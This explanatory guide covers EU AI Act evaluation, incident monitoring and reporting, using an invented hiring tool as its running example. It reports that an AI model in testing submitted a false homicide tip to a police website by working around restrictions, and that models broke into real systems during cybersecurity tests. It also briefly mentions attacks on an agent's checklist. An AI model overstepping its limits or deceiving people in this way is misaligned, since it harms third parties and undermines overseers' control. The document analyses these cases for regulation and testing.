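| Report | Make the results usable for others | Covenance and EUSAiR received charts with commentary, including attack results with and without safeguards |
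| Learn | Draw general lessons | Testing one language would have misled, and the results did not justify switching to the European model |
| Adapt | Change the system, guidance or rules | Covenance added safeguards and committed to testing every language in which the agent will work |

The attacks imitated users who try to get through the agent's checklist without fully answering it. Reporting the results both with and without safeguards was sensible. A legal reviewer mainly wants to know how well the finished product resists attacks. An engineer also needs to know how weak the model is without protection, in case a safeguard fails or somebody switches it off. The agent was vulnerable at first, but the published account gives no success rates, so a reader cannot judge how much the safeguards helped.

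A more basic weakness of the accuracy results is that no data protection specialist supplied the correct answers. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the agent agreed with people outside the field. EUSAiR's lawyers could read the Act and the evaluators could run the software, but neither group could reliably judge the quality of an impact assessment.

Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that *MARLA* improved the outcome. They cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to better regulation. The pilot does give a practical reason to involve a specialist in the field from the start, with or without the five stages.

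### The objection that nobody can certify trust

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust is a relationship between people, which develops over time and requires respect and honesty. On this view, meeting legal and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy, and a critic might conclude that evaluators and lawyers are both assessing the wrong things. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, and recommends long-term collaboration with the communities that a system affects.

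The objection applies strongly to the hiring tool. An applicant rejected 50 times by similar software has good reason to distrust this tool, even if it has a declaration of conformity. A provider can also satisfy a duty to explain its system with a text that no applicant understands. And a company may use its certificates to avoid discussing whether it should rank people at all.

A conformity assessment establishes only whether a provider has met certain duties, and applicants remain free to distrust the tool. Most applicants will never meet the provider, so they cannot build a relationship with it and depend on somebody else to check its claims. Relationships can also mislead. A friendly company that consults everyone may still sell a tool that misreads blind applicants' CVs, and without a test neither the company nor the applicants might notice.

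Amugongo and colleagues say a framework for trust needs audits and routes to liability, among other things. They add that developers should record whom they consulted and how they took those people's values into account. For example, the hiring tool's provider could ask disabled applicants and works councils which errors worry them most before choosing its tests. Their answers might change the metric, but the evaluator would still have to measure it.

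### A procedure for joint review

Evaluators and lawyers often work one after the other, so that the lawyer first sees the tests when it is too late to change them. The provider of the hiring tool could avoid this with the following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole but which draws on the problems above:

1. **Agree on the questions.** The lawyer writes down what each duty requires, and the evaluator replies with what a test can and cannot answer. A recruitment expert checks that the question matters to applicants.
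2. **Agree on the thresholds before testing.** The specification also states who bears the doubt, for example by requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 90%.
3. **Decide who supplies the correct answers.** If no specialist is available, the report says so next to the result.
4. **Keep the findings apart.** The evaluator reports results and their limits without declaring the tool compliant. The lawyer gives a conclusion for each duty, with reasons.
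5. **Use a second legal reviewer for close cases.** The two should rate the evidence separately before they talk, since otherwise the more confident one may simply prevail.
6. **Record disagreements.** The file names the people who disagreed, what they disagreed about and who made the final decision.

The last step is the easiest to skip, because a file without disagreements looks better. But an authority will learn more from a recorded dispute than from a unanimous signature, and people who know what kind of dispute they are having can stop arguing past each other. The provider can add a table like this one to its assurance case:

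| Subject of the disagreement | Example from the hiring tool | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether the new file reader still garbles scanned CVs | Run another test |
| The method | Whether the panel's verdicts are a fair standard | Ask a second panel to judge a sample |
| The meaning of the law | Whether "appropriate" requires more than matching recruiters | Seek legal advice or ask the authority |
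| An acceptable risk | Whether 60% is good enough for specialist posts | Have a named manager decide and give reasons |

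## Monitoring the system in use and reporting incidents

Some weaknesses in the hiring tool appear only once employers use it. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities.

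Suppose the provider updates the tool to version 4.5.0 on 1 March 2028. German employers interviewed 20% of applicants over 50 in the six weeks before the update, and 14% in the six weeks after it. All figures for the tool, here and below, are invented. The table shows the steps from noticing the fall to correcting it.

| Step | What an evaluator can measure | What a legal reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
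| Detect a signal | Whether chance could explain the fall | Which groups and harms the provider has to watch |
| Establish harm | How many older applicants lost an interview | Whether losing it infringed their rights |
| Assess the causal link | Whether the old version would have ranked the same people higher | Whether a link is likely enough to report |
| Decide whether to report | How many people, in which countries | Whether the event meets the definition of a serious incident |
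| Notify | Which facts are firm and which are provisional | Which authority to tell, and by when |
| Investigate | Which component caused the fall | Which evidence the provider must preserve |
| Correct | Whether the fall disappears in a new test | Whether the correction is sufficient |

The steps can overlap. In particular, the provider may have to notify the authority before it has finished investigating.

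### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
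- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition includes harm caused "indirectly", so it does not exclude the hiring tool just because a recruiter makes the final choice of whom to interview. The relevant harm for this tool is the infringement of fundamental rights, which include protection against age discrimination. The definition sets no minimum severity or number of victims for this harm, so, read literally, it covers even a single unlawful rejection.

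The law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions. They are serious only if they also lead to one of the four harms. For example, if the tool ranks 15 applicants badly for a post with 20 interview places, its accuracy falls, but every applicant still gets an interview.

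The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose the tool gives one applicant a very low score because her CV mentions cancer treatment. Among 6,000 applications, one more error lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. If recruiters reread a random 300 of the 4,700 or so rejected applications, they have about a 6% chance of finding hers. Statistical monitoring will almost certainly miss her, so the provider needs a way for applicants to complain.

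### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, but not Articles 72 and 73 in Chapter IX. These articles have therefore applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* entry gives the same date even for systems in regulated products, for which the 2024 text had set a later date.

The two articles may not bind anyone yet, because they cover only high-risk systems. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The exception for older systems in the European Union's amendment also covers both articles. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report before that date, and that an older system will never be covered if it stays unchanged. The hiring tool's new version comes out after that date, so both duties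 apply from its release.

The guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). No final version appears to have come out by early December, so providers cannot yet rely on the draft's definitions and examples.

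### The deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in days are the latest a provider may report. Some summaries confuse these deadlines with those in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The table compares the Code with the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page.

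| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

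A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the hiring tool disadvantages older applicants only in Germany, the provider has up to 15 days to report it. If the same fault affects applicants in Austria and Poland at the same time, the limit may be two days.

Article 73 of the AI Act leaves the reporting of some incidents to other laws. Under the Act, providers of AI in medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights. A death caused by such a device comes under medical device law, so a count of Article 73 reports would leave it out.

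### Telling a fall from chance

To monitor the hiring tool, the provider needs data from the employers who use it. The provider has the scores, but only the employers know whom they interviewed, so its contracts should require them to send back the results. The provider can compare this week's scores with last month's immediately, but recruiters take weeks to judge whether an applicant was suitable, and they rarely learn whether the people they turned down were suitable.

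A large employer with 100 applicants over 50 in each period would have interviewed 20 before the update and 14 after it. The *z* value is only 1.1, so the difference could easily be chance. Across all employers, the figures are 240 of 1,200 before and 168 of 1,200 after, which give a *z* of 3.9. Only the provider can see the combined figures, which is a good reason to make it responsible for monitoring.

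The evaluator can calculate in advance how many applicants are necessary:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 610

The provider needs about 610 applicants aged over 50 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 14% (z = 0.84) while limiting false alarms to 5% (z = 1.96). If a long record has already established the earlier rate of 20%, about 320 applicants after the update are enough.

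Frequent checks require a stricter limit. An evaluator who checks ten groups every week for six weeks runs 60 tests and can expect about three false alarms even if nothing has changed. Requiring a *z* of about 3.3 keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 60 tests near 5%. With 200 older applicants a week and a long record at 20%, a running total would pass this limit in the third week.

Repeat applicants would weaken the evidence. If the 1,200 applications came from 400 people who each applied three times and always got the same result, *z* would drop from 3.9 to 2.3. The evaluator should therefore count people as well as applications.

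Overall figures would not have revealed the problem:

| | Six weeks before | Six weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50, interviewed | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 168 of 1,200 (14%) |
| 50 or younger, interviewed | 1,056 of 4,800 (22%) | 1,128 of 4,800 (23.5%) |
| Everyone, interviewed | 1,296 of 6,000 (21.6%) | 1,296 of 6,000 (21.6%) |
| Impact ratio for the over-50s | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Employers held the same number of interviews but gave 72 of them to younger applicants instead of older ones. If the interview rate for younger applicants had also fallen by about a third, the likely explanation would have been fewer interviews for everyone.

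### When there is enough reason to suspect the update

The timing suggests that the update is responsible, but employers might have advertised different jobs in March. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator runs the old version on the 6,000 applications that arrived after the update. If recruiters had again interviewed the people at the top, 234 applicants over 50 would have got interviews under the old version, compared with 168 under the new one. The update therefore explains 66 of the 72 lost interviews. If the old version had also selected about 168, the provider would have had to look for a cause outside the software.

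After this experiment, the provider could hardly deny a reasonable likelihood that the update caused the fall. Article 73 does not set a required probability, so a cautious legal reviewer might find a reasonable likelihood earlier, once the running total has ruled out chance and nobody can name another change in March.

The reviewer must also decide whether the fall breaks age discrimination law. That depends partly on whether the new version has a better hit rate. The duty not to discriminate applies mainly to the employers, so the provider may have to report an event that suggests its customers broke the law.

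The deadline depends on when the provider "becomes aware" of the serious incident, and the parties could disagree about that date. Suppose the running total raises an alarm on 22 March, and the provider's lawyer concludes on 12 April that the tool has probably caused unlawful discrimination. The report is due by 6 April if the period runs from the alarm, or by 27 April if it runs from the lawyer's conclusion. The provider can avoid the dispute by sending an incomplete report early, which Article 73 allows, and labelling the legal conclusion as provisional.

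### Who must be told, and what happens next

The provider reports to the German market surveillance authority because the incident occurred in Germany. If the AI Office supervised the tool, the provider would report to the AI Office instead. The German authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority.

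Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the 72 applicants. They may never learn that they have a reason to complain, and the logs of their applications could be deleted after six months. Equality bodies could help, but only if the authority gives them enough detail. New York City's bias audit law would not require an incident report for the same fall.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer who overwrites version 4.5.0 to help applicants quickly could destroy evidence. The provider should save an exact copy of that version with its logs, inform the authority and then move employers back to the old version. Waiting for a full explanation would also do harm, because about 12 older applicants lose an interview every week.

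Even if the reviewer concludes that the fall is not a serious incident, Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system if it has reason to believe that the system no longer meets the high-risk requirements.

### Incident duties for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models have separate reporting duties. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Only the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

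| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | The harms in Article 3(49), and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after learning that the model was involved | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

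California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. Deception counts only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has the shortest usual deadline, at 72 hours, but a developer can delay the start of that period by being slow to "determine" what happened.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how uncertain the European duty to report incidents is. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required even this one. The uncertainty did not stop OpenAI from reporting, but a more secretive developer could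 use it to justify staying silent.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test that involved inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

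Most of the 81-day delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the event. Anthropic therefore told the police within 19 days of discovering it, and perhaps much sooner. If a law gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, the 81-day delay could be lawful.

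The tip probably met none of the legal definitions:

| Rule | Why the tip probably falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Article 73 | A general model in a company's own test is not a high-risk system on the EU market, and nobody in the EU appears to have suffered one of the listed harms |
| Article 55 and the Code | Even if the model counts as one with systemic risk, the tip caused no known serious harm, and filling in a public form is not a cybersecurity breach |
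| SB 53 | Nobody died or was injured, and the model misled the police website, not its developer's controls |
| RAISE Act | The law was not yet in force, and its definition is close to California's |

Broader definitions would cover the event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A false tip about a murder could cause harm if a detective believed it and questioned an innocent person. The website's spam filter prevented that, but the model would have behaved the same way if the filter had failed. A law that covers only harm that has already happened leaves out such warnings.

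Anthropic nevertheless disclosed the tip, notified the government agencies involved in this and similar cases, and briefed the White House. The company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police objected that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, a harm that none of these definitions covers.

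### Why incidents go unreported

A provider controls most of the evidence that could show whether it has an incident to report. The reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares results across age groups may never trigger it. A report can also lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or the loss of a customer, while the benefits go mostly to applicants and to other companies that could learn from it. The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could still use the facts in it.

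Article 72 requires providers to collect data actively, so failing to look for problems can itself be a breach. This partly counters the incentive not to look. An authority can ask which groups the provider monitored, how small a fall in performance it could have detected, and who received the alarms. But a provider can still choose broad age groups or a high alarm threshold. The monitoring plan should therefore state the smallest change monitoring must detect, and the provider should explain why smaller changes are tolerable.

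Two independent sources can give a rough idea of how many cases are missing. Suppose monitoring finds 40 wrongful rejections, applicants' complaints reveal 30, and 6 cases appear in both lists. Complaints have then revealed 6 of the 40 cases found by monitoring, or 15%. If they reveal the same share of all cases, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different cases, so about 136 would be missing from both. The estimated total of 200 assumes that the sources are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious cases, they will overlap more, and the true total will be higher.

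### What incident databases can and cannot show

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw largely on news reports. They show what can go wrong and how similar failures recur in different companies. They cannot show how often a system fails, because they don't record how many times people used it without an incident.

Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for one hiring tool and 3 for another. The first tool has processed 3 million applications and the second 100,000, so the second has the higher reported rate, at 30 incidents per million applications compared with 4. Even these rates can mislead if one provider finds half of its incidents and the other a tenth. A provider that improves its monitoring will also have more incidents to report, so it will appear to become less safe.

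Companies' own reviews can supply the missing denominator for an incident rate. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items in connection with its models' break-ins at three organisations, or about two organisations for every 100,000 items. This rate is rough because several items may concern the same organisation. It also comes from cybersecurity tests, in which models are supposed to attack systems, so it is a poor guide to how often a customer's model would break into something.

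Authorities lack even basic counts of AI incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. California will publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year from 2027. These summaries will be more useful if developers also state how much they used their models and how they searched for incidents.

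### Turning incidents into new tests

Article 9 requires providers to use monitoring data in their risk management. After the fall in interviews, the hiring tool's evaluator can repeat the test with paired CVs, this time changing only the graduation year, to check whether it contributed to the fall. The tool may also react to other signs of age, such as old job titles or long careers, so the evaluator should run every new version on a fixed set of past applications and compare its impact ratio for the over-50s with the old version's.

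As with the accuracy test, the provider should withhold some of the new cases from the engineers. It should also check that the correction has not moved the disadvantage to another group, such as parents returning to work.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. To test whether this works, evaluators could give the old and new models the same tasks on copies of public websites and count how often each submits a form when it should stop. The copies must be disconnected from the internet, or a model could submit a form to a real website during the test.

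When an incident goes unnoticed for weeks, the provider should also test its monitoring. The hiring tool's provider could take a year of past results, secretly lower one group's interview rate by six percentage points, and measure how many days pass before someone reports the drop. For the false tip, a similar test would be to have a model submit a marked form to a dummy website and see whether anyone notices within a day.
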